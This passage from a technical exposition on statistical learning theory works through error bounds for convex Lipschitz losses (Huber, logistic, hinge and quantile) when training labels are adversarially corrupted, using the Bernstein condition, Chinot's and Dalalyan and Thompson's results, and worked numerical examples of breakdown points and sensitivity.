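For the squared loss, D_i(f) contains the term −2(Y_i − f*(X_i))(f(X_i) − f*(X_i)). The label error multiplies the difference in predictions, so the same steps cannot remove the label. Chinot and colleagues note that the complexity term for Lipschitz losses does not contain the labels.

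For linear models with weights within distance r of the target's, the largest value of the signed sum divided by N is r times the length of (σ_1X_1 + … + σ_N X_N)/N. With p standard Gaussian inputs, that length is at most √(p/N) on average. For p = 25 and N = 10,000, this bound is 0.05, so a model at distance r can gain an advantage over f* of the order of 0.05Lr by chance.

### The Bernstein condition

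We also need to know how strongly the clean data favour f*. The Bernstein condition with constant A is

‖f − f*‖² ≤ A × (excess risk of f).

A model at distance d from f* therefore has an excess risk of at least d²/A. If the excess risk is a parabola with curvature k, it equals kd²/2 at distance d, so A = 2/k, and a small A means that the risk rises steeply away from f*. For the median of standard normal labels, the expected absolute loss has curvature 0.80 at its minimum, which gives A = 2.5 close to the median.

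The condition also limits random fluctuations. The Lipschitz inequality bounds the mean squared difference between the losses of f and f* by L²d², which the condition bounds by AL² times the excess risk. A model that is nearly as good as f* therefore has nearly the same loss as f* on most examples, so the difference between their average losses on the sample varies little by chance. This is why the excess risk can shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N. Alquier and colleagues also allow the risk to be flatter near f*, by replacing the squared distance in the condition with a higher power, but the resulting bounds on distance shrink more slowly.

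They require the condition to hold for every model in the class. Chinot and colleagues show that this is a severe restriction. By the Lipschitz inequality, a model at distance d from f* has an excess risk of at most Ld. The condition then implies d² ≤ ALd, or d ≤ AL, so every model in the class must be within AL of f*.

When the absolute loss is used to estimate the median of standard normal labels, no single A bounds the ratio of squared distance to excess risk at every distance. The ratio grows from 2.7 at distance 1 to 10.9 at distance 10 and 101 at distance 100, because the expected loss is almost a straight line far from the minimum. Linear regression with Gaussian inputs has the same problem, since weight vectors can be any distance from the target's. Restricting the weights to a ball solves it, but A then has to grow at least in proportion to the ball's radius.

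Chinot and colleagues instead require the condition only for models at distance r from f*, where r is the error bound their theorem guarantees. As N grows, r shrinks, so the condition concerns only models close to f*. For uncorrupted data, they show that under this condition, with high probability, the fitted model is within r of f* and its excess risk is at most r²/(2A).

### A bound for arbitrarily corrupted labels

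Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, extends this result to corrupted labels. Let O be the set of corrupted examples and |O| their number. The remaining examples are independent draws from the clean distribution, and nobody needs to know which examples are which. With probability at least 1 − q, the distance between the fitted model and f* is at most a constant times the largest of

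r_N, AL√(log(1/q)/N) and AL|O|/N,

where r_N is the rate for clean data. The second term is the price of high confidence and is usually small. For a fixed level of confidence, the error is therefore of order

r_N + AL|O|/N.

The excess risk is of the order of this error squared, divided by A. The theorem holds for any convex Lipschitz loss, and a second version gives the same form of bound for fits penalized by a norm. The bounds do not depend on how large the corrupted labels are. The noise in the clean labels may also be heavy-tailed, and Chinot's examples include Cauchy noise, which has no mean.

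The proof compares the training loss of f* with that of a model f₁ at distance exactly r from f*. On the clean examples, the expected loss of f* is lower by at least r²/A. By the contraction principle, sampling variation can reduce this gap by an amount of order Lr√(p/N) for a linear model with p inputs.

On a corrupted example, the label may favour f₁, but only by L|f₁(x) − f*(x)|. The inputs of the corrupted examples are clean, so this gap in predictions averages about r or less. Together, the corrupted examples can therefore lower the average loss of f₁, relative to that of f*, by only about Lr|O|/N. Leaving out constants and the confidence term, f* still has the lower training loss if

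r²/A > Lr√(p/N) + Lr|O|/N, which means r > AL(√(p/N) + |O|/N).

The advantage of f* grows with r², while the amounts that can offset it grow only with r.

The argument so far covers models on the sphere of radius r around f*. For a model f outside the sphere, the straight line from f* to f crosses the sphere at some f₁. If f is five times as far from f* as f₁ is, then because the loss is convex, the average training loss rises at least five times as much from f* to f as from f* to f₁. The rise to f₁ is positive, so f also has a higher training loss than f* and cannot be the fitted model. Corrupted labels therefore cannot create a second minimum outside the sphere. This step can fail for losses that are not convex, such as the log Huber penalty.

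For the median of a very large sample of standard normal labels, a tenth of them corrupted, the argument gives a bound about twice the largest possible shift. The expected absolute loss on a clean label is 0.0333 higher at the constant prediction 0.29 than at 0. Clean labels make up nine tenths of the data, so they contribute 0.0300 to this gap in the average loss over all labels. The corrupted tenth can reduce the gap by at most 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.0290, so the average loss is still higher at 0.29 than at 0. The median therefore stays within 0.29 of zero wherever the corrupted labels lie. The largest shift they can actually cause is 0.14.

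### What the proof needs

The step that limits the influence of bad labels would fail if the inputs were corrupted. It uses the average gap between the predictions of f₁ and f* on the corrupted examples, which can be arbitrarily large if someone can choose the inputs x.

The predictions must also have light tails or stay within a fixed range near f*. In the light-tailed case, Chinot assumes that the difference between any model and f* is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Linear models with Gaussian inputs satisfy this. In the bounded case, models within distance r of f* must predict within a fixed constant, such as 1, of f* at every input. For linear models with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, this holds if no input is longer than a constant multiple of √(N/p), which is 20 for N = 10,000 and p = 25. Without some such condition, a few corrupted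 labels could fall on genuine but enormous inputs and have a large effect.

The adversary may choose the corrupted labels freely but not which examples to corrupt. The theorem requires the inputs of the corrupted examples to look like any other inputs. For example, suppose f₁ and f* are linear models at distance 1 with Gaussian inputs. The average gap between their predictions is 0.80 over randomly chosen examples, but 2.34 over the 5% of examples where they disagree most. An adversary who could see the inputs before choosing which examples to corrupt would corrupt the labels of that 5%.

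The theorem allows at most as many corrupted labels as clean ones, but in practice the limit is lower. The Bernstein condition has to hold at a distance of at least cAL|O|/N, where c is the constant in the theorem, and it can never hold beyond AL, so the corrupted share cannot exceed 1/c. The theorem shows how the error grows with the number of corrupted labels, but it cannot be used to certify a particular fitted model because Chinot does not give a value for c.

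### Five hundred bad labels in ten thousand

For linear regression with the Huber loss and p standard Gaussian inputs, Chinot's bound, apart from the confidence term, is a constant times AL times the larger of √(p/N) and |O|/N. With 25 inputs and 10,000 examples, √(p/N) is 0.05, and the corrupted share |O|/N reaches that value at √(pN) = 500 corrupted labels. Up to that point, the error is of the same order as with clean data, though the corrupted labels may still increase it by a constant factor. The confidence term makes no difference here unless q is below e^(−25).

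The table gives the larger of the two terms, which has to be multiplied by AL and the unknown constant.

| Share of labels corrupted | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Increasing the data from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples raises the number of harmless bad labels from 500 to 5,000, but lowers their share from 5% to 0.5%. More data reduces the error from noise but not the error from a fixed share of corrupted labels. If 5% of the labels are bad, the extra 990,000 examples therefore do not improve the bound.

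The bound depends on the product AL, which does not change when the loss is rescaled. Halving the loss halves L, but it also halves every excess risk, which doubles A. AL has the same units as the labels. For the median of normal labels with standard deviation σ, it is about 2.5σ, so a given share of corrupted labels causes more error when the clean labels are noisier.

A small L does not protect against corrupted labels if A is large. In the earlier example of 501 labels at 1000 and 500 at 0, changing one label moved the median by 1000. If we treat the original 1001 labels as the clean distribution, the prediction 0 is 1000 away from the median, but its excess risk under the absolute loss is only 1000/1001, so A has to be 1,001,000. With L = 1 and |O|/N = 1/1001, the term AL|O|/N is 1000, which equals the distance the median moved.

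### Sparse regression and an extra logarithm

Chinot's theorem builds on an earlier result for sparse linear regression. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ₁-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (Dalalyan and Thompson, 2019) studies linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, where the number of weights p may exceed N but only s of them are nonzero. The weights are estimated by minimizing the Huber loss plus a penalty on the sum of their absolute values.

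The same estimator has another description. Give each example its own adjustable correction t, subtract it from the residual r, and pay a penalty of δ|t| for using it. The best choice of t minimises

(r − t)²/2 + δ|t|.

If |r| ≤ δ, the best correction is zero and the cost is r²/2. For a larger residual, the best correction leaves a residual of size δ and the total cost is δ|r| − δ²/2. This is the Huber loss, so minimising it amounts to least squares with a separate correction for each label, where most corrections are zero.

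Earlier proofs estimated the weights and the corrections together, and obtained an error from corruption of order σ√(|O|/N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Dalalyan and Thompson treat the corrections as a nuisance that nobody needs to estimate well, and show that the same estimator has an error of order

σ√(s log(p/q)/N) + σ|O| log(N/q)/N.

The first term also involves a constant that measures how strongly the inputs are correlated. With 100 bad labels among 10,000, |O|/N is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. But for q = 0.01 the logarithm is 13.8, which raises the new term to 0.138. If we ignore the unknown constants, the new bound is smaller here only when fewer than about 50 labels are corrupted. Dalalyan and Thompson also call the constants "too large for being of any practical relevance".

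Chinot's bound for the same problem contains |O|/N without the logarithm. It allows a constant fraction of bad labels, whereas Dalalyan and Thompson's condition limits their number to a multiple of N/log N. It also does not require Gaussian noise. However, when there are more than about √(s log(p) N) bad labels, the penalty weight λ in Chinot's theorem depends on s and |O|, which are normally unknown.

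Unlike Chinot's theorem, Dalalyan and Thompson's covers an adversary who looks at the inputs before deciding which labels to corrupt. This is because its proof relies on properties of the inputs that hold for every possible set of corrupted examples at once.

### Whether another method could do better

When the model is a single constant, no method can avoid an error proportional to the corrupted share. Suppose the clean labels are normal with variance 1 and centre either −0.14 or 0.14. An adversary who controls a tenth of the labels can make the data follow the same density in both cases, 0.9 times the larger of the two normal densities at each point. Nine tenths of the labels come from the true distribution, and the corrupted tenth fills in the difference. The two cases are then indistinguishable however much data there is, so any method is wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them. Corruption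 can shift the median by at most 0.14, so no other method has a better worst case. For a small corrupted share ε, the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε.

Chinot argued that the same holds for regression, even when the inputs are clean. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that the argument is incorrect in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* by constructing an estimator that beats the supposed limit. The argument fails because Chinot's construction concentrates the corrupted examples at inputs where two candidate models disagree, which changes the distribution of the inputs.

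In their setting, each label is corrupted with probability ε, and the corrupted value can depend on the input in any way. For p standard Gaussian inputs and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the best possible error is of order

σ√(p/N) + σε/√(log(Nε²/p + e)).

The second term tends to zero as N grows, so a method can still converge to the correct weights even when a constant fraction of labels is corrupted.

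With a single input, an error of b in the slope of the line changes the prediction at x by b|x|, whereas corrupting a share ε of the labels at x can shift their median by at most about 1.25σε. Examples with a large |x| therefore determine the slope more precisely. Diakonikolas and colleagues discard every example with |x| below a threshold t and fit the absolute loss to the rest, which reduces the error from corruption to about σε/t. Extreme inputs, which robust methods usually discard, are the most useful here because the inputs are known to be clean.

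The improvement is modest. With 25 inputs and 5% of labels corrupted, the logarithmic factor divides the corruption term by 1.15 at N = 10,000 and by 2.15 at N = 1,000,000. The method also has to search over all directions in the input space, which is computationally infeasible with many inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that this heavy computation is unavoidable. They consider statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses only approximate averages of the data. Any such algorithm that improves on an error of order σε needs either exponentially many queries or a query of exponentially fine precision.

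They also show that the linear rate, √(p/N) + ε in units of σ, is a lower bound for any method if the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt after seeing the inputs. So convex Lipschitz losses still have the best known error among practical methods, up to constants and logarithms. But when the corrupted positions are random, this limit comes from computation, not from the information in the data. Later in 2026, *RobustLDS*, a paper on learning linear dynamical systems from corrupted data, still cites Dalalyan and Thompson's rate for sparse regression with corrupted labels.

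### Weaker adversaries and shifted test data

Corruption does much less damage if it is independent of the inputs, as when a faulty instrument adds errors unrelated to x. Errors that have the same distribution at every input cannot be mistaken for a change in the weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite results showing that the optimal error in this case is of order σ√(p/N)/(1 − ε), provided that this quantity is small enough. With 25 inputs, 10,000 examples and half the labels corrupted, it is 0.1σ, only twice its value with clean labels.

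*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) goes beyond error rates in this setting by constructing a confidence interval for a single weight. The usual approach, deriving the limiting distribution of the estimate, is impossible when the corrupted errors can have any distribution. Constructing the interval does not require knowing what fraction of labels is corrupted.

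Another extension allows the test data to differ from the clean training distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) considers the worst expected loss over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the clean one. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a linear model, moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most L‖w‖d. For convex Lipschitz losses, the worst case therefore becomes the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty on the size of w. An adversary also corrupts a fraction of the training examples, including their inputs, so minimising the penalised average loss alone is not enough. The paper combines this minimisation with algorithms from robust statistics that supply approximate information about the clean inputs.

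## Worked bounds for the logistic and hinge losses

In the general theorem, corruption adds an error of order AL|O|/N. The logistic and hinge losses both have L = 1, so any difference between them must come from A, the constant in the Bernstein condition. A depends on how confident the predictions of f* are for the logistic loss, and on how predictable the labels are for the hinge loss.

### Logistic loss: confident predictions have little curvature

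The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^m) and curvature e^m/(1 + e^m)² at margin m. A logistic model with prediction f(x) gives the label +1 the probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The slope has size 1 − P if the label is +1 and P if it is −1, but the curvature is P(1 − P) in both cases. The expected loss at x therefore has curvature P(1 − P) whatever the true label probabilities are.

| Prediction | P | Curvature P(1 − P) | 1/curvature | A = 2/curvature |
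|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 | 301 |

The inverse curvature is exactly e^f + 2 + e^(−f), so it grows exponentially with the size of the prediction, while L stays at 1. The last column gives A for models close to f* when every prediction of f* has the size shown. The guarantee is therefore weaker when f* makes more confident predictions.

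Alquier and colleagues use a much larger constant, A = 4e^(2b), for models whose predictions all lie between −b and b. With b = 5, A is about 88,000, although the smallest curvature on that range gives a constant of 301.

A realistic f* makes confident predictions at some inputs and uncertain ones at others. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and f* is linear with a weight vector of length R. Its predictions then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Even when R is large, a share of the predictions of order 1/R lies close to zero, where the curvature is high. For weight vectors of length at most R, Alquier and colleagues prove that A grows no faster than R³, up to an unspecified constant. The exponent 3 can be explained by calculating the curvature at f* directly.

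| Length R of the weight vector | A for a change of direction | A for a change of length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 14 |
| 3 | 17 | 72 |
| 10 | 51 | 1,630 |

Inputs near the decision boundary give a lot of information about the weight vector's direction but little about its length, because lengthening the vector hardly changes a prediction close to zero. Even so, 1,630 is far below 44,000, the value A would have if every prediction had size 10.

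### A condition that keeps A finite

Chinot and colleagues give a condition that also covers other input distributions. First, the difference between any model and f* must not have very heavy tails, meaning that for some ε > 0, its norm of order 2 + ε is at most C′ times its root mean square. Second, the predictions of f* must lie between −c₀ and c₀ for all but a fraction 1/(2C′)^((4+2ε)/ε) of inputs.

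For linear models with Gaussian inputs we can take ε = 2, which gives C′ = 3^(1/4), about 1.32. The permitted fraction is then 1/48, so f* may be extremely confident on about 2% of inputs. If the weight vector has length 1, c₀ is 2.31.

The constant A also depends on r, the distance from f* at which the Bernstein condition has to hold, because a model at distance r can be more confident than f*. In the Gaussian example, the argument uses the curvature at a prediction of c₀ + 6.9r. Chinot and colleagues point out in their paper on penalised fits that the dependence on r matters little once there is enough data for r to be small. At r = 0.1, the argument gives A = 69, about five times the value of 14 from the direct calculation.

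Corruption makes the condition harder to meet because r has to be at least a constant times A|O|/N, and A grows exponentially with r. Even if the unknown constant were 1, no r would satisfy both requirements in this example once more than 0.16% of labels were corrupted. The direct calculation is less restrictive because A rises only from 14 near f* to 18 at distance 1.

### Hinge loss: the labels supply A

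The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the corner. Let η be the probability that the clean label at x is +1, and suppose η = 0.9. For predictions f between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

0.9(1 − f) + 0.1(1 + f) = 1 − 0.8f,

which is lowest at f = 1. Above 1, the label +1 costs nothing and the expected loss is 0.1(1 + f), which rises again. The best prediction is therefore 1. The expected loss rises by 0.8 per unit below it and by 0.1 per unit above it.

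The best prediction is +1 if η > 1/2 and −1 if η < 1/2. The expected loss rises at rate |2η − 1| as the prediction moves from there towards the other class, and at a rate equal to the probability of the rarer label as it moves the other way. Let α be a lower bound on both rates at every input. Moving a prediction a distance d from the best one raises the expected loss by at least αd, which is at least αd² when d ≤ 1. Chinot and colleagues obtain A = 2/α, where the factor of 2 allows for a few inputs at which d exceeds 1.

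The assumption that η stays away from 0, 1/2 and 1 keeps α above zero. At η = 1/2, every prediction between −1 and 1 has the same expected loss, so the clean data do not determine f*. Near 1/2, a few bad labels can reverse the best prediction. If η = 0.505 and 2% of the labels at that input become −1, the share of positive labels falls to 49.5% and the best prediction changes from 1 to −1.

A different problem arises at η = 1, where the label is always +1. The predictions 1 and 1,000 both have zero hinge loss, so a fitted model can be arbitrarily far from f* with no excess risk. The same happens at η = 0 with the signs reversed. Excess risk therefore cannot bound the distance to f* in these cases, but this does not harm classification.

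Restricting predictions to the range from −1 to 1 prevents overshooting, which removes the problem at η = 0 and η = 1. The distance d is then at most 2, so d is at least d²/2, and A = 2/|2η − 1| is enough.

| Probability of the likelier label | Rise towards the other class | Rise in the opposite direction | A, predictions unrestricted | A, predictions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 100 | 100 |
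| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 200 | 2.04 |

Alquier and colleagues use the restricted range and assume that η differs from 1/2 by at least τ. They give A = 1/(2τ), which is too small by a factor of 2. If the label is always +1, then τ = 1/2 and their formula gives A = 1. But the prediction −1 then has a squared distance of 4 and an excess risk of 2, so A has to be at least 2. The correction changes the constants in their theorem but not the rate.

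Both groups also assume that f* is the best possible classifier, with value +1 or −1 at every input. If the model class does not contain that classifier, f* will lie on the linear parts of the expected loss at some inputs. Because the loss has no curvature there, a different model could have a higher expected loss at some of these inputs and a lower one at others, with the same overall expected loss as f*.

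For linear models this assumption is severe. A linear function can equal 1 or −1 at every input only if the inputs all lie on two parallel planes, and Gaussian inputs do not. The spread of the inputs can instead give the average loss curvature. As the weights change, examples gradually cross the corner at margin 1, so the average slope changes smoothly even though the slope for each example jumps. Dedieu cites conditions for this: within each class the inputs have a continuous density, the two densities cover the same region, and their second moments are finite. Dedieu's error bound also assumes that the resulting curvature is bounded away from zero in the relevant sparse directions.

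### Two per cent of labels corrupted

Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are corrupted, so |O|/N = 0.02. Chinot works out applications only for the Huber loss, but we can substitute the values of A above into the general theorem. The third column below must be multiplied by the theorem's unspecified constant c. The last column is the distance from f* to the model that predicts zero everywhere, and a bound larger than that distance is of little use.

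| Loss and setting | A | AL × 0.02 | Distance from f* to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, weight vector of length 1 | 14 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Logistic, weight vector of length 10 | 1,630 | 33 | 10 |
| Hinge, likelier label has probability 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hinge, likelier label has probability 0.51 | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The hinge rows restrict predictions to between −1 and 1. The logistic rows use Gaussian inputs and the value of A near f*.

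The other term, r_N, also depends on A and L. For logistic regression with 25 inputs, it is of order AL√(25/10,000) = 0.05A, with another unspecified constant. With a weight vector of length 1, r_N is 0.7 and the corruption term is 0.28, leaving out the constants. In this bound, 2% corruption therefore adds no more error than ordinary sampling does, up to a constant.

One specific attack gives a comparison for the logistic bounds. Suppose the clean labels follow the logistic model, the sample is very large, and an adversary gives a random 2% of examples the label opposite to the one f* predicts. Setting the average gradient to zero shows that a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.92, a distance of 0.08 from f*, while one of length 10 shrinks to 5.1, a distance of 4.9. L and the corrupted share are the same in both cases. The fact that A grows with confidence therefore reflects a real weakness,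 even if the bounds exaggerate it.

### Rates without a separate corruption term

Alquier and colleagues apply their theorem to three classification problems. As before, f* is the best model for the distribution that generates the training labels, including any errors in them.

The first problem is sparse logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. If the inputs are Gaussian and only s of the p weights in f* are nonzero, the excess risk and the squared error in the weights are both of order s log p/N. If f* is not sparse, the excess risk is still at most of order ‖w‖₁√(log p/N), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of f*. The unspecified constants depend on A, which depends on the maximum length R allowed for the weight vector.

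Alquier and colleagues improve the logarithmic factor by using the SLOPE penalty, which penalizes the largest weights more heavily than the smallest and can be set without knowing s. The rate becomes s log(ep/s)/N, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. For p = 1,000, s = 100 and N = 10,000, this lowers the rate from 0.069 to 0.033, ignoring constants. Dedieu uses the ordinary penalty and obtains a rate of s log(p/s)/N for the squared error in the weights, or 0.023 here, and this result also covers the hinge loss. It requires p ≤ s^(3/2), which rules out very sparse models. With 1,000 weights, for example, at least 100 must be nonzero. The ordinary penalty must also be set using s.

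The second problem is the support vector machine with a bounded kernel. The excess hinge risk is at most of order

‖f*‖ × √(average of k(X, X))/√N,

where ‖f*‖ is the norm of f* in the kernel's feature space. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so the bound is a constant times ‖f*‖/√N. It shrinks more slowly than the sparse logistic rate, which is proportional to 1/N. The theorem requires the best classifier, with its values of ±1, to belong to the kernel class. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's class are continuous, so there has to be a gap between the inputs where the best prediction is +1 and those where it is −1.

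The third problem, one-bit matrix completion, fits the assumptions on the hinge loss much better. For example, a table might have a row for each of m viewers and a column for each of T films, with each entry recording whether the viewer likes the film. We observe N entries at random, with errors, and want to predict the rest. The input x is a position in the table, and the model is a matrix M whose entry at that position is the prediction. Since we can choose each entry of M separately, the predictions can take the values ±1 that minimise the expected hinge loss.

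To predict unseen entries, the table needs some structure. Alquier and colleagues assume that the matrix of best predictions has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic patterns. They restrict the entries of M to the range from −1 to 1 and minimise the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. If all positions are about equally likely to be sampled and η stays at least τ from 1/2, then with high probability

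excess hinge risk ≤ C × rank × max(m, T) × log(m + T)/N.

The constant C depends on τ and on how uneven the sampling is. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank 3 with 200,000 observations, the bound is 0.11 times C. Alquier and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor and a constant factor.

The low-rank assumption applies to the matrix of signs, which makes it demanding, because the signs of a low-rank matrix usually form a matrix of higher rank. Alquier and colleagues simulated 200 by 200 tables with 20% of the entries observed and no errors in the labels. Methods based on the hinge and logistic losses both recovered every entry when the sign matrix itself had rank 3. When the labels were the signs of a Gaussian matrix of rank 3, the hinge method misclassified 6.7% of entries and the logistic method 5.1%. Each figure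 comes from a single run.

### From excess risk to mistakes

Users of a classifier care about how many mistakes it makes. A classifier's excess classification error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier.

For the hinge loss, the excess risk bounds this directly. Take an input with η > 1/2. The best prediction, 1, has an expected hinge loss of 2(1 − η). A model that predicts the wrong class has f(x) ≤ 0, and its expected loss is at least 1. The excess is at least 1 − 2(1 − η) = 2η − 1, which is also the additional probability of a mistake, η − (1 − η). Averaging over inputs gives

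excess classification error ≤ excess hinge risk.

The comparison works because the best classifier also minimises the expected hinge loss. Rosasco and colleagues point out that the squared and logistic losses lack this property. Because of this property, the bound on excess hinge risk in one-bit matrix completion is also a bound on additional mistakes, provided that f* is the best possible classifier. If f* is only the best model in a poor class, we can infer little about mistakes from a small excess risk.

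For the logistic loss, the best prediction is log(η/(1 − η)), and predicting the wrong class can cost very little. At η = 0.55, the wrong class raises the probability of a mistake by 0.1, but a prediction just on the wrong side of zero raises the expected logistic loss by only 0.005. In general the additional loss is at least (2η − 1)²/2, which leads to

excess classification error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

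An excess risk of 0.01 thus limits additional mistakes to 1 percentage point for the hinge loss and 14 points for the logistic loss. Alquier and colleagues prove the same rate for the excess logistic and hinge risks in one-bit matrix completion, but the logistic loss gives a weaker guarantee on mistakes because its bound depends on the square root of the excess risk. They give this as a reason to prefer the hinge loss.

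The advantage is smaller than it looks, because their hinge theorem already assumes that η stays away from 1/2. Under that assumption, the logistic loss does not need the square root either. If the likelier label always has probability at least 0.9, predicting the wrong class adds at least 0.4 times as much to the logistic risk as to the classification error, so the excess classification error is at most 2.5 times the excess logistic risk. The remaining difference is that the best signs must have low rank for the hinge loss, and the values log(η/(1 − η)) must have low rank for the logistic loss. When Alquier and colleagues predicted whether MovieLens users would give a film at least 4 out of 5, all their methods had almost the same error rate.

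### Distance to f* is not accuracy

The attack on logistic regression shrank the weight vector's length from 10 to 5.1 but did not change its direction, because the Gaussian inputs are symmetric. The sign of w·x does not depend on the length of w, so every predicted class stayed the same. The fitted model therefore made no additional mistakes despite being 4.9 away from f*, but its probabilities were less extreme than they should have been. With less symmetric inputs, label flips can also change the weight vector's direction and cause mistakes.

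A small distance does not guarantee the same classes either. A model that predicts 0.01 everywhere and one that predicts −0.01 everywhere are only 0.02 apart, yet they disagree on the class of every input. Under the assumptions for the hinge loss, f* is always +1 or −1, so a model must differ from f* by at least 1 wherever it predicts a different class. A model at distance r from f* can therefore disagree with it on at most a fraction r² of inputs, or 4% for r = 0.2.

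## Worked bounds for the quantile and Huber losses

Under the quantile loss, a label's pull depends only on which side of the prediction it lies: labels above pull up with force τ, and labels below pull down with force 1 − τ. In the simplest case there are no inputs and the model is a single number c. The forces balance when

τ × (share of labels above c) = (1 − τ) × (share of labels below c),

which happens when a share τ of the labels lies below c. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, derives the same condition by differentiating the expected loss. The derivative is F(c) − τ, where F(c) is the probability that a label falls below c.

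Now replace a fraction ε of a very large sample with extremely high labels. None of them lies below c, so the clean labels alone have to supply the share τ. That requires (1 − ε)F(c) = τ, or

F(c) = τ/(1 − ε).

The estimate is therefore the clean distribution's quantile at level τ/(1 − ε) instead of τ. For standard normal labels with ε = 0.1, the level for the median rises from 0.5 to 0.556 and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.14, the same shift used earlier to check the general theorem. With ε = 0.05, the estimate of the 0.9 quantile moves from 1.28 to 1.62.

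Extremely low labels all lie below c, so c becomes the quantile of the clean labels at level (τ − ε)/(1 − ε). If the corrupted 5% are low instead of high, the 0.9 quantile falls only from 1.28 to 1.25, because the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.1 for labels below c and 0.9 for labels above it.

### How many outliers a quantile can tolerate

With ε = 0.1, the level for the 0.9 quantile becomes 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the estimate goes to infinity. The outliers pull it up with a total force of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The clean labels pull it down with at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, when they all lie below the estimate, and this is not enough to keep it finite.

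In general, high outliers can push the estimate arbitrarily far once ετ ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − τ), which simplifies to ε ≥ 1 − τ. Low outliers can do so once ε ≥ τ. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far, is therefore min(τ, 1 − τ) for a quantile, as *When large n is not enough* (2015) also finds. It does not depend on the clean distribution, because far from the data only the loss's two slopes matter.

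A low breakdown point matters for prediction intervals. Alquier and colleagues suggest estimating the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles to get an interval for an unseen value. For standard normal labels, the interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64. If 2% of the labels are extremely high, the upper end rises to 1.87 and the lower end hardly moves. At 5%, the upper end is infinite.

The same breakdown points hold for one way of extending quantiles to vectors. In *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles*, Avella-Medina and González-Sanz (2024) study quantiles defined by matching the data to a reference distribution with the least total movement. They prove that a point at depth τ has breakdown point τ, up to 1/2 for the median.

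### Slope divided by density

For small ε, the level τ/(1 − ε) is about τ + ετ. Near the quantile, F rises at a rate equal to the density of the clean labels there, so the estimate has to move by about

ετ/density.

Low outliers shift the quantile down by about ε(1 − τ)/density. The table gives the values for standard normal labels when 0.5% of them are extremely high.

| Quantile τ | Density there | τ/density | First-order shift | Actual shift |
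|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 1.25 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 5.1 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Going from the 0.9 to the 0.99 quantile raises the Lipschitz constant by a tenth but the sensitivity by a factor of seven, because few clean labels lie that far out. Judged by the Lipschitz constant alone, the two estimates would seem about equally robust. The first-order formula also becomes less accurate as ε approaches the breakdown point, which is 1% for the 0.99 quantile.

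A sample quantile of n clean labels has a standard error of about √(τ(1 − τ)/n)/density, which also has the density in its denominator. For the median of 10,000 standard normal labels, the standard error is 0.0125. Ten extremely high labels shift this median by a tenth of the standard error, and 100 shift it by a full standard error. This explains the result in *A universal robustification procedure* (2022) that contamination leaves the limiting distribution of a sample quantile unchanged as long as the number of bad labels grows more slowly than √n.

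### The density in the Bernstein condition

The expected quantile loss has slope F(c) − τ, so its curvature at c is the density of the labels at c. If the density is at least α everywhere between the true quantile and the other predictions considered, the Bernstein condition holds with A = 2/α.

Alquier and colleagues use this constant for models whose predictions lie between −b and b. They assume that the true quantile belongs to the class and that, at every input, the density is at least α within 2b of that quantile. The density assumption is very restrictive for labels with light tails. With b = 5 and standard normal noise around the median, the density at distance 10 is below 10⁻²², so A exceeds 10²². Standard Cauchy noise has far heavier tails, and the same calculation gives only A = 635.

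Chinot and colleagues avoid this oddity by requiring the density bound only near f*. For linear models with Gaussian inputs, the density bound has to hold within about 3.5r of f*(x), where r is the error bound. They obtain A = 4/α. The extra factor of 2 accounts for the few inputs where the predictions of f and f* differ by more than about 3.5r.

With the direct value A = 2/α and α close to the density at the quantile, the general corruption term AL|O|/N becomes

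2 × L/density × |O|/N.

When τ is at least 1/2, L = τ and this term is twice the first-order shift from high outliers, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. For the 0.9 quantile with 1% corruption, the term is 0.10 and that shift is 0.05. Low outliers would shift the estimate by only 0.006, but the theorem uses the loss's steeper slope for every outlier.

### Only the side of the line matters

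In quantile regression, a label can move any distance without changing the fit, as long as it stays on the same side of the fitted line. Suppose a label lies above the line and moves up by d. This adds τd to the loss of the fitted model and of every model close enough to it that the label lies above its prediction too. The fitted model therefore still has the lowest total loss among nearby models and, because the total loss is convex, among all models.

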